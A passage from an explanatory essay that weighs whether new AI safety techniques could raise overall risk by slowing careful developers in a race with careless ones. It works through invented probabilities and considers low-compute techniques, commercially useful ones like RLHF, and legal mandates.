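2. Careful developers progress more slowly than careless ones, because safety work takes time, money and computing power.
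3. Careless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, careful developers adopt new safety techniques and careless ones mostly don't.

If all four premises are true, each new technique slows the careful companies a little, and by the first premise that small disadvantage becomes a large one. A careless company then builds the most powerful AI. The conclusion is that advocates should put more effort into laws that make everyone adopt the results of safety research, not that the research should stop.

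An invented example shows when the conclusion follows. Let p be the chance that a careful company leads when AI becomes dangerous:

total risk = p × (risk if careful company leads) + (1 − p) × (risk if careless company leads)

Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of leading, and the risk is 5% if it leads and 20% if a careless company does. The total risk is then 11%. A new technique cuts the risk if the careful company leads to 2%, but slows that company so much that its chance of leading falls to 40%. The total risk rises to 12.8%. In this example, the technique increases the total risk only if the careful company's chance of leading drops below 50%. If that chance fell only to 58%, the total risk would be about 9.6%, down from 11%.

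The third premise is plausible almost by definition. The fourth fits much of the evidence, such as the Chinese developers that still had no published safety framework long after their American rivals had one. The first is less certain because followers have often caught up within months, but it could become truer as AI does more of the research.

The second premise is the weakest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get the best grades in the AI Safety Index and also make some of the most capable models. This suggests that money and computing power have so far mattered more than the time lost to safety work. It doesn't prove that caution has no effect on their progress, because these companies are also among the richest developers and might be further ahead if they were less careful.

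Safety techniques can also need little compute, as activation probes do. In a slightly modified race model, such a technique can lower the risk of disaster even if only the leading team uses it. Suppose it halves the speed that the team gives up for each unit of safety. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the team can then raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster drops from 70% to 40%.

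Some safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also improve the product. This gives even companies that care little about safety a reason to copy them, though they may copy only the profitable part.

Governments can also require a technique. In the invented example, a law that made both companies use it would restore p to 60% and cut the careless company's risk from 20% to 8%, lowering the total risk to 4.4%. The benefit depends on enforcement and on whether the law covers the developers most likely to refuse. A requirement would help least with open-weight models, because users may be able to remove their safeguards after release.
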